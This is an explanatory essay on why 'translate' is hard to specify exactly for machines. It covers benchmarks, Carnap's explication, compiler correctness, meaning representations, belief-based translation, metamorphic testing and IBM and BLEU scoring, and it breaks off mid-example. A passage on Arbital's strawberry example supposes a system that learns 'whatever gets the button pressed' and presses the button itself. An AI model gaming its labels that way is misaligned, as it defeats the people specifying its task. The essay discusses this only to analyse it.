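# Specifying a narrow AI task: what "translate" means and how a machine's version can match human intuition

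## What does it take to specify a task such as "translate"?

Translating means producing a text in one language that has the same meaning as a text in another. Machine translation, in which a computer program does this, is one of the oldest tasks in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. The strongest programs today are large language models, general-purpose systems that learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) notes that some researchers now consider machine translation as good as lay human translators in well-resourced languages, while the public still finds it unreliable.

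People use the word "translate" without difficulty, but nobody has written a definition of it that a machine could apply to every pair of texts and always match human judgement. Such a definition would be a specification, which is a statement of a task precise enough that one can tell whether a given output fulfils it.

A French hospital might issue the warning "Le patient ne doit pas prendre ce médicament." A competent translator might write "The patient must not take this medicine" or "The patient is not to take this medication", and both are acceptable. A third version, "The patient must take this medicine", omits the "not" and could cause serious harm. The French sentence is called the source text, and each English version is a target text.

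The third version is good English, so a reader who knows no French would not suspect that it is wrong. Researchers therefore distinguish adequacy from fluency. Adequacy is how much of the source text's meaning the target text keeps. Fluency is how natural the target text sounds in its own language to someone who cannot see the source text. "The patient not must take this medicine" has the opposite fault, because its English is broken but a nurse would still know to withhold the medicine.

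An early written form of the pair is in the Linguistic Data Consortium's *Linguistic Data Annotation Specification* (2002), a guideline for people judging English translations of 100 Chinese and 100 Arabic news stories. Its definition of fluency is a little narrower, covering only grammar. Both definitions allow for degrees, but neither sets a threshold. The version without "not" keeps the patient, the medicine and the act of taking it, so it preserves most of the information but almost nothing that matters to the patient.

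### Doing the task and stating the task

A bilingual nurse can translate the warning immediately but would struggle to state a rule that separates good translations from bad ones. Conversely, once a French speaker has written down the instruction "it must forbid the patient to take the medicine", someone who knows no French can check an English version against it.

Zouhar and colleagues measured how much the two abilities differ in machines. They collected 3,456 texts, images and recordings, in 109 languages, that leading systems translate badly. Each contributor supplied a correct translation and one or more rules (1.8 on average) that any acceptable translation must satisfy. A language model then checks each output against the rules. One item is the English sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record". Systems translating it into Czech chose a word for female nurses,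 which the rule for this item excludes because the nurses are men.

Language models given only the source text satisfied all the rules for 7.2% of items. This rose to 12.9% when they wrote their own rules before translating, and to 89.8% when they were given the human rules. So the models could usually meet the requirements, but they couldn't reliably identify which ones mattered on their own.

The size of the jump is somewhat misleading. Contributors kept an item only if at least eight of ten systems failed on it, so 7.2% doesn't estimate how well machines translate ordinary text. Some rules also give away the answer, such as the one saying that "babka" has to mean the pastry, which leaves the model little to work out. Each rule also applies to only one item, and writing a new rule for every sentence in the world would still not specify "translate".

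A general specification has to meet three demands:

- It is precise: two people who apply it to the same pair of texts get the same answer.
- It can be checked, by means that somebody actually has.
- Its verdicts match those of competent people.

Meeting one or two of these is easy. "The English must have as many words as the French" is precise and easy to check. The French warning has eight words, so "The patient is not to take this medication" and "It will rain in Paris all day tomorrow" both pass, but "The patient must not take this medicine" fails because it has seven. "Keep the meaning" is much closer to what competent people think, but it is vague. A pharmacist may well object to translating "ne doit pas" as "should not" where a novelist would accept it. One could instead require the English to produce in its reader exactly the thoughts that the French produces in a French reader, but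 nobody would know how to check that.

The third demand raises a further difficulty, because competent people want to know what a translation is for. "Le patient" can mean a particular patient or patients in general, so the right English on a chart is "The patient must not take this medicine", while on a leaflet it might be "Patients must not take this medicine". Professional translators settle such points beforehand in a document that they, too, call a specification. According to *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (Kayano and Sugawara, 2025), it always covers purpose, audience and style, and may add terminology, legal requirements or a length limit. The paper also cites Multidimensional Quality Metrics, a widely used scheme for marking translation errors, which defines a good translation as one that has the accuracy and fluency its audience and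 purpose require and complies with whatever else the parties have agreed.

This helps a human translator a great deal because it narrows the choice among good translations, and assessors who share clear criteria agree with one another more often. But it assumes that everyone involved already knows what accuracy is. A translator can use "for nurses, formal, British spelling" to choose among good translations, but a machine can't learn from it what makes any of them a translation.

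Researchers have tried four ways of supplying the missing part. The first is an exact definition, which states formally which pairs of texts count as translations. The second is a score, which gives a number instead of a yes-or-no verdict. BLEU, for example, scores a machine's wording by comparing it with a human translation. The third is human judgement, in which bilingual people read both texts and decide whether one translates the other. The fourth is a plain-language request, such as "translate this into English", which relies on what the system has already learned about the word "translate". This last approach suits Eric Drexler's picture of translation as a bounded service.

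### Pointing at a task with examples

The same difficulty arises for any task that people give a capable machine. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, discusses the obstacles to building an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broad human-like abilities, that carries out limited jobs for its users. *Task identification problem*, a companion page on the explanatory website Arbital, covers the specification part, which is conveying the next task to the system and settling which outcomes count as fulfilling it. The page treats this as mainly a problem of communication, but depending on how the system works, its designers may be unable to use language and have to convey the task through labelled cases instead.

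Limited tasks are appealing partly because they should be easier to describe. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* argues that an adequate description of "cure cancer", including not killing the patients, might be simpler than a description of everything people value. In the discussion below it, Paul Christiano, another researcher in the field, doubts that it would be much simpler, because he does not see how a machine could carry out instructions well without being good at predicting what its user would object to. Yudkowsky replies that a cautious machine could make a burrito without predicting what people would think of the long-term effects of machine-made burritos. Translation partly supports both views. Choosing between "the patient" and "patients" depends on a guess about what the user wants, but no translator needs a view on whether the hospital prescribes wisely.

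Labelled cases have their own problem, which Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* illustrates with the task of putting a strawberry on a pedestal. One person places objects on the pedestal, some of them strawberries, and a second person presses a button on seeing a strawberry. The system is supposed to learn the concept from these button presses, which serve as labels. But each press comes at the end of a chain of causes: a strawberry grows, someone puts it on the pedestal, the second person sees it, recognizes it as a strawberry, and presses the button. The people intend the label to refer to the strawberry, but the data record only the button press.

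Suppose the watcher slips and accidentally presses the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. The scarf gets a positive label because the button was pressed, which has nothing to do with strawberries. In general, a concept from late in the chain fits the labels better than one from early in it, because it reflects everything that happened before, including errors. So if a system can model the whole chain, the hypothesis that fits best is "whatever gets the button pressed". A plastic strawberry that fools the watcher satisfies that hypothesis, and so does a small robot that presses the button itself. Experiments don't help, because each time the system tries one of these tricks, the button is pressed and the label comes back positive.

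In translation, the labels are the translators' own texts. The English in each text depends on the meaning of the French sentence, what the translator took it to mean, and the phrases the translator favours. Suppose a company trains a system on thousands of French leaflets and their English versions, in which its translators regularly mistranslated "ne doit pas" as "should not". A system that predicts their English as accurately as possible will write "should not" too. A slip that happened once in ten thousand pairs has little effect, but copying a regular mistake improves the system's predictions.

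Human translations do contain such things. In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Subramonian, Daumé and colleagues (2023) list incorrect reference translations (the human versions with which researchers compare a machine's output) as a common fault in translation benchmarks. Kayano and Sugawara studied corporate statements from 33 Japanese companies, whose official English versions were mostly human work as far as the companies disclosed. Two professional evaluators gave these versions worse error scores than any of four machine-made alternatives, though the panel was small and style errors counted about twice as much as accuracy errors. More relevant here, the official versions and Google Translate's output both relied on relative clauses and long strings of joined clauses, which probably echo Japanese sentence structure. The machine may have picked these up from human translators or directly from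 the source texts, and the comparison cannot show which. *Lost in Literalism* (2025) makes a stronger connection, linking the stilted, over-literal wording known as translationese in language models to their supervised training, in which they learn from examples with the desired answer attached.

The part of the strawberry story in which the system seizes the button does not carry over so directly. A system that learns from a fixed file of translations has no button to seize, and it can go wrong only by copying what is in the file. One remedy on Arbital is to keep the system close to the examples it has already seen, but for translation this would preserve the translators' habits along with their skill. Another is to have the system ask its user which of several concepts was meant. That would work well for "le patient", where the alternatives are few and the user knows the answer, but less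 well for a habit that neither the user nor the translators have noticed.

### How often researchers define the task

If examples leave the task open, researchers need to state in words what they are after. *The Great Misalignment Problem in Human Evaluation of NLP Methods* (Hämäläinen and Alnajjar, 2021) examined whether they do. The study searched the 2020 papers of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose annual meeting is a leading conference in the field, for abstracts that mention human evaluation. From the 79 results, it randomly selected ten papers that had used human judges. It checked whether each paper defined its problem, whether the method followed the definition, and whether the questions put to the judges matched either one. A paper on generating poems, for example, had to say what it meant by that instead of only naming the topic. If its program handled metre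 and rhyme, the judges should have rated those instead of how "poetic" the result felt.

Six of the ten papers did not define their problem. In one paper the definition, method and evaluation all matched, but it studied a component inside neural networks, not a language task. Another gave an explicit mathematical definition of its problem but asked its judges unrelated questions, so precision alone did not help. Hämäläinen and Alnajjar say that many papers on machine translation take the meaning of "translation" for granted and go straight to raising a score. They grant that a definition matters less where an objective measure exists. But human judges need questions to answer, and those questions have to be derived from a definition.

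Ten papers is a very small sample, as the two authors admit. Six out of ten is statistically compatible with a true share anywhere from about a quarter to nearly nine tenths. The papers also date from before language models became dominant in much of the field.

Later surveys are larger, and their results are mixed. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. Of these, 78.2% came with a definition of what they measured. That is far more than four in ten, though one would expect it from people whose purpose is to build a measure. Nearly half of those definitions (47.8%) were contested, so about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 recent papers in which people judged long machine-written texts, excluding translations.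 Only around half included the guidelines for the judges or a reason for judging the chosen qualities.

*Pearmut* (2026) surveys 108 translation papers from three major 2025 conferences. Human evaluation was present in 26, missing in 55 and unnecessary in 27. When it was present, the procedure was often improvised or not described at all. None of these later surveys counts how many translation papers define translation, so they neither confirm nor refute Hämäläinen and Alnajjar's remark on that point.

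People in the field do not seem to miss having a written definition. When Subramonian and colleagues asked 46 practitioners how clearly and consistently the community understands eight language tasks, machine translation came out as one of the better-defined ones, although the respondents thought poorly of its metrics. Everybody agrees about the hospital warning, and a task whose everyday cases are that clear will feel well defined to those who work on it, even if nobody has written the definition down. Subramonian and colleagues also list sources of disagreement. How much adequacy is enough is a matter of opinion. An ambiguous source text may have no equally ambiguous counterpart in the target language. A translator working from a language without grammatical gender into one that has it may have to supply a fact that the source text leaves open.

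## Can translation be defined exactly?

An exact definition of an everyday word will usually disagree with ordinary usage somewhere, but this isn't always a flaw. People used to call whales fish. Biologists adopted a narrower concept that excludes whales because it was more useful for their research. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used this example in 1950 to explain what he called explication, which means replacing an inexact concept with an exact one that serves the same purpose.

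The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its article on Carnap, gives the four criteria by which he judged an explication:

- Similarity: the new concept should preserve the intended uses of the old one, though the two may disagree about particular cases.
- Exactness: clear rules should govern the new concept, preferably in logical or mathematical terms.
- Fruitfulness: the new concept should be useful, for example in stating general laws.
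- Simplicity: if several candidates do equally well on the other criteria, the simplest is best.

All four are matters of degree, and Carnap did not think that a concept has only one correct explication. None of them requires that anyone be able to check whether the concept applies, so a machine's task needs that as an additional requirement. Carnap also asked that, before the defining starts, the old concept be "made as clear as possible by informal explanations and examples" (quoted in De Benedetto 2023). For "translate", this would mean setting aside the senses in which a doctor translates research into practice or a geometer translates a triangle.

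Another philosopher, Peter Strawson, objected that replacing a vague concept with an exact one changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Carnap replied that many philosophical problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear when it is removed. This reply is less convincing for translation. A nurse who needs the French warning in English would still need it if the word "translate" were perfectly clear, and even an exact definition would be useless to her if it approved "The patient must take this medicine". Similarity to the ordinary concept therefore matters more for translation than it did for whales.

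It is hard to know in advance whether a definition that fits familiar cases will also fit new ones. In *What's So Bad About Ad-Hoc Mathematical Definitions?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, johnswentworth illustrates this with an invented story. A telephone company wants the signals an enemy can observe to contain no information about a secret message. It measures information with the squared correlation coefficient, a standard measure of how closely two quantities follow a straight line. The choice looks sensible because the coefficient is zero when neither quantity carries information about the other, is one only when each determines the other, and is the same in both directions. The company designs its system to have zero correlation, but the enemy can still read the messages.

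For example, suppose the secret is the hour of an attack, either one or four o'clock. The visible signal is a square root of the hour, with its sign decided by a coin toss, so the enemy sees 1 or −1 if the attack is at one, and 2 or −2 if it is at four. The positive and negative cases cancel out, which makes the correlation exactly zero, but the enemy can find the hour by squaring the signal. The company relied on zero correlation meaning no information, but only the converse is true.

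In the story, Claude Shannon's mutual information solves the problem:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

Here H(X) is the average number of bits needed to send X, and H(X | Y) is the average number needed if the receiver already knows Y. The hour of the attack takes one bit to send, but no bits if the receiver has seen the signal, so the mutual information is one bit. According to johnswentworth, the argument about saved bits allows only one formula, while many formulas share the three attractive properties of squared correlation. For example, one could apply the exponential function to both quantities before correlating them. If the intuitive arguments fit many definitions, there is little reason to expect an arbitrary choice among them to work in new cases.

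Two logical properties of translation are not enough to define it. If A translates B, then B translates A, and if B also translates C, then A translates C. But "has the same number of words as" and "was written on the same day as" also have both properties, so any argument that singles out translation has to involve meaning.

A unique formula can still miss part of what its user wanted. A message encrypted with a public key, together with that key, is enough in principle to determine the original text, so the mutual information is high even if no existing computer could recover the text. Whether the encrypted message and key "contain the information" depends on whether one cares about what they determine in principle or what an enemy could recover in practice.

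### Translating programs

A compiler translates a program from a language that people write, such as C, into instructions for a processor. For compilers, "translate" can be defined exactly to mean producing output whose observable behaviour the source program allows. CompCert, a C compiler intended for critical embedded software, has a mathematical proof that it translates correctly in roughly this sense. The theorem is that whenever CompCert compiles any source program without reporting an error, the observable behaviour of the resulting code improves on one of the behaviours allowed for the source program.

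The observable behaviour of a program includes its inputs and outputs, and whether it finishes, runs forever or "goes wrong" by attempting something undefined, such as dividing by zero. The theorem refers to "one of" the allowed behaviours because C leaves some choices open. Suppose a program adds the results of two functions, one of which prints "a" and the other "b". The compiler may put either call first, so both "ab" and "ba" are correct.

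The word "improves" covers a different case, in which the source program goes wrong but the compiled program does not. For example, a program might print a line, then divide one by zero and never use the result. A compiler may drop the useless division, and the compiled program then finishes normally. A simpler version of the theorem, in CompCert's *Context and motivations*, requires the compiled program's behaviour to be one of the source program's possible behaviours. Read strictly, that would exclude this harmless case.

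The developers proved the theorem with Coq, a program that checks each step of a proof. Tests also support the theorem. By early 2011, researchers had spent about six processor-years running randomly generated programs through CompCert with a tool called Csmith. The version then under development was the only compiler they had tested in which they could not find errors that produced incorrect code.

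This is about as good as a specification gets, but it depends on a mathematical account of both languages that assigns behaviours to every program. If that account misdescribes C, the theorem is about some other language. It also leaves out several things that people may want from a translation:

- Readability. The output can be incomprehensible to people. This does not matter for a processor, but it would matter to a company that wants its old C programs rewritten in a newer language for its engineers to maintain.
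- Speed and memory use. A correct program that takes a year to answer has the same observable behaviour as one that takes a second.
- Success. The theorem only applies if the compiler reports no error, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it perfectly.

A language model that rewrites a program in another language gives no such guarantee. Users can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results, but this checks only the inputs they try. A translated calendar program could match the original on every date in 2025 and still fail on 29 February 2028. The exact definition is still useful for testing because it makes any difference outside the allowed behaviours an error.

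The definition would not carry over to French even with a complete mathematical account of the language. When C leaves the order of two functions open, the compiler may choose either order. "Le patient" also leaves a choice open, but a translator can't pick either reading freely, because on a chart the wrong one changes who should go without the medicine. The warning also can't be run like a program. It has an effect only when somebody reads it, and that effect depends partly on the reader.

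### Comparing formal meanings

One way around this is to write down a sentence's meaning in a formal notation, without relying on a reader. Translating would then mean finding a target sentence with the same formal meaning as the source. Van Noord, Abzianidze and colleagues (2018) tried this comparison in *Evaluating Scoped Meaning Representations*, using short English texts and their German, Italian and Dutch translations.

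Their notation breaks a sentence into small statements called clauses. "She fled Australia" becomes a list: there is a female person, there is an act of fleeing, she is the one who flees, the place she leaves is a country, its name is Australia, and the fleeing happened before now. The concepts in these clauses come from WordNet, a database with a separate entry for each sense of a word, so a table to eat at is distinct from a table of figures.

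Words such as "not" and "must" each open a box that contains whatever they apply to. In "The patient must not take this medicine", the "not" box is inside the "must" box. In "The patient need not take this medicine", the order is reversed. A notation without boxes might list the same elements for both sentences, although the first forbids the medicine and the second makes it optional.

Van Noord and colleagues considered handing the two representations to a theorem prover, a program that could determine whether they are logically equivalent. This would be the ideal comparison in their view, but it gives only a yes or a no. They instead wrote a tool that pairs up the people, things, events and boxes in two representations so that as many clauses as possible match. It then calculates an F-score from precision P, the share of clauses in one representation that have a match, and recall R, the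 same share for the other:

$$F = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

For example, the Dutch translation of "She removed the dishes from the table" literally means "She uncluttered the table". After the tool discards redundant clauses, the English has ten and the Dutch has eight. The Dutch doesn't mention the dishes, and its verb expresses a different concept. Seven clauses match, which is 7/10 of the English and 7/8 of the Dutch, giving an F-score of 77.8%.

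Most translations scored far higher:

| Translation | Texts compared | Average F-score | Texts that differed from the English |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 579 | 98.4% | 61 (10.5%) |
| Italian | 341 | 97.6% | 46 (13.5%) |
| Dutch | 355 | 98.3% | 37 (10.4%) |

Van Noord and colleagues then examined the differences by hand. In 38% of cases, a human annotator had made a mistake. In another 34%, one language used a definite description where the other did not. For example, English speakers say that someone "has long hair", while Italians say "ha i capelli lunghi", with "the" before "hair". Another 15% came from translated names, because the notation did not record that "United States" and "Stati Uniti" are the same country.

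Only the remaining 13%, about 19 of the 144 texts that differed, had a non-literal or wrong translation, and even some of these translations were good. One Dutch translator rendered "Tom lacks experience" as "Tom has no experience", and a German one rendered "can't use chopsticks" as "can't eat with sticks".

The method mostly raised false alarms when used to detect bad translations, although it did help the team find mistakes in their own annotations. The high scores are also less impressive than they look. To save work, the team had projected the analysis of the English sentences onto the other languages before people corrected it, which probably made the representations more alike. The sentences were also short, averaging fewer than six words and punctuation marks in the English part. And each sentence received only its most probable interpretation, which removed ambiguity before the comparison.

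Producing the representations automatically was harder. The best of three simple programs reached an F-score of 53.9% against the hand-checked versions. A program that always gave the representation of "He smiled" reached 43.3%, because short past-tense sentences have so much in common. These were only baselines, but they show that a score of 40% or 50% can mean very little.

The matching score has a more serious problem, as the hospital warning shows. Leaving out tense, a simple representation of "The patient must not take this medicine" has seven clauses: the patient, the medicine, the taking, who takes, what they take, "must" and "not". The version without "not" has six. The first five clauses match, but matching the taking requires pairing the "not" box in the first sentence with the "must" box in the second, so "must" has no match either. The F-score is 10/13, or about 77%, and adding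 tense, which both sentences share, would only raise it. A mistake that could kill someone therefore scores at least about as well as the harmless Dutch sentence about the table.

Logical equivalence would catch the missing "not", but it is too permissive. "Either it is raining or it is not" and "Every nurse is a nurse" are logically equivalent because both are always true, yet neither is a translation of the other. Someone would also have to program a theorem prover with the fact that lacking something is the same as not having it, and with similar facts about thousands of other words. Neither method accounts for sound or tone, so a translation that lost a pun could still pass.

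A usable definition would have to fall somewhere between matching clauses and logical equivalence. Competent translators find the right point for each sentence, but they do so partly by considering how a reader will interpret it.

### Same beliefs or same actions

In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) define translation by its effect on a listener. They studied neural networks that learn to play cooperative games by sending each other messages. In one game, two cars that cannot see each other have to cross the same area without colliding. The messages are lists of numbers, called neuralese, and the networks learn how to use them during training. The researchers wanted a dictionary that matched these lists with short English phrases. Nobody speaks both languages, so there were no translated pairs to learn from.

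One paper compares two criteria for when one message translates another. The belief criterion requires both messages to lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation, while the action criterion requires them to lead the listener to do the same thing.

The two can conflict, as in this small game from the paper. One language has a name for each of three shapes, and the other has only the words "few" and "many", which describe the number of sides. The speaker sees one of the shapes, and the listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the shape's size. The shape with few sides is large. Of the two with many sides, the hexagon is large and the other is small.

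Suppose the speaker says "hexagon". "Many" is the truthful translation, but it leaves the listener unsure which lever to pull. "Few" is false, since a hexagon counts as having many sides, yet it makes the listener pull the right lever every time. The action criterion therefore requires the translator to say something false.

In a hospital, "This medicine has been recalled" would make a nurse withhold the medicine just as reliably as "The patient must not take this medicine". The first sentence could therefore count as a translation of the French warning under the action criterion, although it is about something else and may be untrue. But the nurse would also withhold the medicine from every other patient, so the actions match only if one looks at a single patient.

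Carnap found a similar ambiguity in the word "confirm". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguished evidence that makes a hypothesis likely from evidence that makes it more likely than before. A test that raises the probability of a rare disease from 1% to 15% confirms it only in the second sense. Arguments that mix the two senses lead to absurd results, such as every statement confirming every other, and separating the senses avoids them. Separating belief from action is useful for the same reason, since "The English should have the same effect as the French" could refer to an effect on either one.

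Andreas and colleagues choose the belief criterion, because they want people to understand what the networks are communicating as well as to cooperate with them. To make it exact, they need a formula for what a listener believes. Let z be a message, x_a the speaker's situation and x_b the listener's own situation. The listener's belief is a probability for each situation the speaker might be in:

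$$\beta(z, x_b) = p(x_a \mid z, x_b) = \frac{p(z \mid x_a)\,p(x_a, x_b)}{\sum_{x_a'} p(z \mid x_a')\,p(x_a', x_b)}$$

This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to update probabilities on new evidence. A situation becomes more probable if it was plausible to start with and if a speaker in it would tend to send that message. The difference between the beliefs that z and a proposed translation z′ produce is then

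$$q(z, z') = \mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}\big(\beta(z, X_b)\,\|\,\beta(z', X_b)\big) \mid z, z'\right]$$

The symbol D_KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero if they are identical:

$$D_{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\beta') = \sum_{x_a} \beta(x_a)\,\log\frac{\beta(x_a)}{\beta'(x_a)}$$

E denotes an average over the contexts in which the messages occur. The best translation of z is the z′ that makes q smallest.

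In the lever game, a listener who hears "hexagon" assigns the hexagon a probability of one. A listener who hears "many" assigns it one half, if the shapes are equally common. The divergence between these two beliefs is log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. After hearing "few", the listener assigns the hexagon a probability of zero, so the divergence is infinite. "Many" is therefore the better translation under the belief criterion, even though the listener will sometimes pull the wrong lever.

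Andreas and colleagues prove that in a simple game with rewards between 0 and 1, translation lowers the average reward by at most √(2D) if q is at most D and the listener acts sensibly on its beliefs. For D = 0.02, the loss is at most 0.2. Once D reaches 0.5, the bound is no longer useful, because the loss can't exceed 1 anyway. So beliefs that match closely lead to actions that are nearly as good, but the theorem provides no useful bound when the two languages divide up the world differently, as they do in the lever game.

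In the driving game experiment, pairs of people played almost 400 games and exchanged more than 2,000 messages. A listener received a translated message and had to pick the speaker's true situation out of two. With belief-based translation, the listener was right 57% of the time when a network spoke to a simulated person, and 61% of the time in the other direction. Random translations scored 50%. A more conventional method, which picks the phrase that people most often use in the same situation, scored 45%. Without translation, the networks understood each other 85% of the time, and the simulated listener understood real people 77% of the time.

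The belief criterion did better than its rivals in the driving game, but the translations were still poor. It did much better in simpler games about colours and birds, and for colours the simulated listener even scored slightly higher with translated messages than with human ones. The scores for human understanding are approximate, since the simulated listener agreed with real people on only 77% of the driving messages. The formula can identify the best phrase available, but that phrase may convey little if people and networks talk about different things while they drive.

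The belief criterion gives "translate" an exact definition, based on the idea that a translation should produce the same thoughts in its reader. But calculating q requires a list of possible situations, their probabilities and a model of what speakers say in each. A driving game supplies all of this. For French and English, the list would have to include everything that people talk about. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that more than one translation would be consistent with even complete knowledge of what speakers do.

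The criterion also depends on who is reading. Suppose a French newspaper reports that a pupil got 18 in an exam. French readers know that marks usually go up to 20, and conclude that the pupil did extremely well. An English reader who takes the number for a percentage concludes that the pupil failed. To produce the same belief, the translator has to write something like "18 out of 20", which adds words that aren't in the source. Many translators would do this in a newspaper, but would be more reluctant to do it in a witness statement, where readers want to know exactly what the witness said.

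### Properties that any translation should have

Even without a full definition, one can state conditions that translations should usually meet and look for violations. *Testing Machine Translation via Referential Transparency* (He, Meister and Su, 2020) uses the condition that a phrase should have a similar translation wherever it occurs. The name comes from programming, where an expression is referentially transparent if replacing it with its value doesn't change what the program does. This is true of the square root of nine but not of the current time, since its value depends on when the program runs.

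Their tool, Purity, needs no reference translations and no bilingual judge to find suspicious cases. It works in four steps:

1. It analyses the grammar of a sentence and extracts noun phrases. It discards phrases with more than ten words, and those with fewer than three words once it ignores common ones such as "the" and "is".
2. It pairs each phrase with the whole sentence, and with any longer noun phrase that contains it.
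3. It sends both members of each pair to the translation system separately.
4. It counts the words in the translation of the phrase that are missing from the translation of the longer text. If there are more than a chosen number d, it reports the pair.

If r is the phrase, C(r) the longer text that contains it and T the translation system, the count is

$$dist = |BoW(T(r)) \setminus BoW(T(C(r)))|$$

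BoW stands for "bag of words", a list of the words in a text and how often each occurs, without their order. The symbol between the two bags means removing from the first everything that is also in the second. The order is left out deliberately because the words of a phrase may legitimately be separated or reordered inside a longer sentence.

He and colleagues ran the test on 200 sentences from CNN, which Google Translate and Bing Microsoft Translator turned into Chinese. With d = 0, a single missing Chinese character triggered a report, and the test found 123 faulty translations by Google and 142 by Bing. Two of the three researchers read every report, and about 79% contained a real error. With d = 2, this rose to 94% (115 of 122), but the test missed many more errors. Both companies have changed their systems since then, so the counts show what the test can find rather than how good the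 services are now.

The most common error was a wrong word or phrase, such as "the General Motors plant" becoming the General Motors company. Some translations had the right words but the wrong relation between them, so "approval on two separate occasions" became an instruction to approve two occasions. Others left something out. In a sentence about "chummy bilateral talks", the system omitted "chummy", though it had translated the word when given the phrase on its own. Other translations repeated something or attached a description to the wrong part of the sentence.

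The team also tried using the reports to repair a translation system. They trained their own system, found 42 errors in it with Purity, and trained it further on corrected translations. It then translated 40 of the 42 texts correctly, without getting noticeably worse on a standard test. Because it had just been trained on those texts, the result shows that the errors can be fixed but not that the system would avoid similar ones elsewhere.

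A correct translation can fail the test. Most of these false alarms came from phrases with more than one good translation. Bing used two different Chinese words for "parts" in "other parts of the world", and both were right. Names can cause the same problem, since Chinese has two accepted ways to write "Ruth". Other false alarms came from errors in the grammatical analysis. Purity extracted the supposed phrase "foreign makers thanks" from a sentence about makers who built factories in the South "thanks to" lower costs, and Google translated "thanks" as an expression of gratitude.

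Other languages would cause more systematic false alarms. He and colleagues acknowledge that a language's structure could break their assumption, and German is an obvious candidate. "The new hospital director" is "der neue Krankenhausdirektor" on its own, but in "I saw the new hospital director" it becomes "den neuen Krankenhausdirektor". German grammar requires two of the three words to change, so the test would report an error with d = 0 or d = 1. Comparing the dictionary forms of words would avoid this, but the test would then miss mistakes in the endings.

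Passing the test proves even less than failing it. Only 139 of the 200 sentences contained a phrase that Purity could use, so it could not test the others. A system that always translated "ne doit pas" as "should not" would pass, because the test checks only for consistency. Even a system that answered every text with "It will rain in Paris tomorrow" would get a perfect result, because no word would ever be missing.

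That system fails a different test. He and colleagues mention concurrent work based on the rule that sentences with different meanings should not have identical translations. One could add more rules, such as that numbers should stay the same and negative sentences should stay negative. Each rule would exclude some bad translations, but most would need exceptions. For example, "Tom lacks experience" contains no "not", but its Dutch translation is explicitly negative.

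The telephone company in johnswentworth's story could have patched its measure in a similar way, by requiring more and more functions of the signal and the secret to be uncorrelated. That list would be complete once it covered all such functions, because the mutual information would then be zero. Translation has no comparable result that a tester could use to determine when the list of rules is complete.

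## How is translation quality turned into a score?

Researchers who cannot write a complete list of rules for translation often score translations instead. They can then rank two translations even when nobody can define the boundary between good and bad. But every scoring method implies some definition of a good translation, and a few of those definitions are badly wrong for the hospital warning.

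### The most probable translation

Brown and colleagues (1993), a group at IBM, treated translation as a guess about a hidden sentence. They pretended that every French sentence had started out as an English one, and that some random process had then turned it into French. The program has to recover the English. Given a French text f, it picks the English text e for which this product is largest:

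$$\hat{e} = \arg\max_e \; P(e)\,P(f \mid e)$$

By Bayes' rule, this is also the English text that is most probable given the French.

P(e) is the probability of the target text as a piece of English. The program estimates it from English texts alone, so it roughly measures fluency. For example, "The patient not must take this medicine" gets a very low value. P(f | e) is the probability that the English text would turn into the French one, which is closer to adequacy. Estimating it requires texts that exist in both languages, and the IBM group used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament.

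In the simplest of their models, each French word comes from one English word, or from an "empty" word if it has no English counterpart:

$$P(f \mid e) = \frac{\epsilon}{(l+1)^m}\prod_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{i=0}^{l} t(f_j \mid e_i)$$

Here m is the number of French words, l the number of English words, e₀ the empty word, and ε a constant. The quantity t(f_j | e_i) is the probability that the English word e_i produces the French word f_j.

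The French warning has eight words, and two of them, "ne" and "pas", normally come from "not". Suppose, using invented numbers, that the sum in the formula for each of them is 0.4 if the English contains "not" and 0.01 if it doesn't, and that the other six sums are the same either way. Then the French is (0.4/0.01)² × (7/8)⁸, or about 550, times as probable given "The patient must not take this medicine" as given the version without "not". Even if English writers used the version without "not" three times as often, the correct version's score would still be about 180 times as high.

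This model ignores word order, so "This medicine must not take the patient" gets the same P(f | e) as the correct translation. Only P(e) lowers its score, because such wording is rare in English texts. The group's later models took word positions into account.

On this definition, a good translation is the English that the French most probably came from, according to the texts the program has counted. A mistranslation that is common in those texts, such as "should not" for "ne doit pas", therefore counts as correct. Current systems directly estimate the probability of the target text given the source text, but a definition based on that probability has the same weakness.

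One entry in the 2025 competition for translation metrics at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) scored each translation using only the average probability that a language model gave to its words, after some calibration. Its rankings of translation systems matched human rankings slightly less well than those of a control metric that received the source text but not the translation (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*).

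### Counting words shared with a reference

BLEU, which another IBM group published in 2002, compares the machine's text with a reference translation. It checks how many of the machine's words, word pairs and longer runs also occur in the reference:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \times \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p_n\right), \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \ge r \\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c < r \end{cases}$$

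The precision p_n is the share of n-word runs in the machine's text that also occur in the reference. Each run counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference, so "the the the the the the the" gets 1/7 for single words if the reference has one "the". The brevity penalty BP depends on the length c of the machine's text and the length r of the reference. When the score uses only single words and word pairs, the penalty lowers the score of the two-word output "the patient" from perfect to 0.08.

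Suppose the reference for the French warning is "the patient must not take this drug", which has seven words. With single words and word pairs only (N = 2), the dangerous translation "the patient must take this drug" scores as follows:

- All six words occur in the reference, so p₁ = 6/6 = 1.
- Of the five word pairs, "the patient", "patient must", "take this" and "this drug" occur in the reference, but "must take" does not. So p₂ = 4/5 = 0.8.
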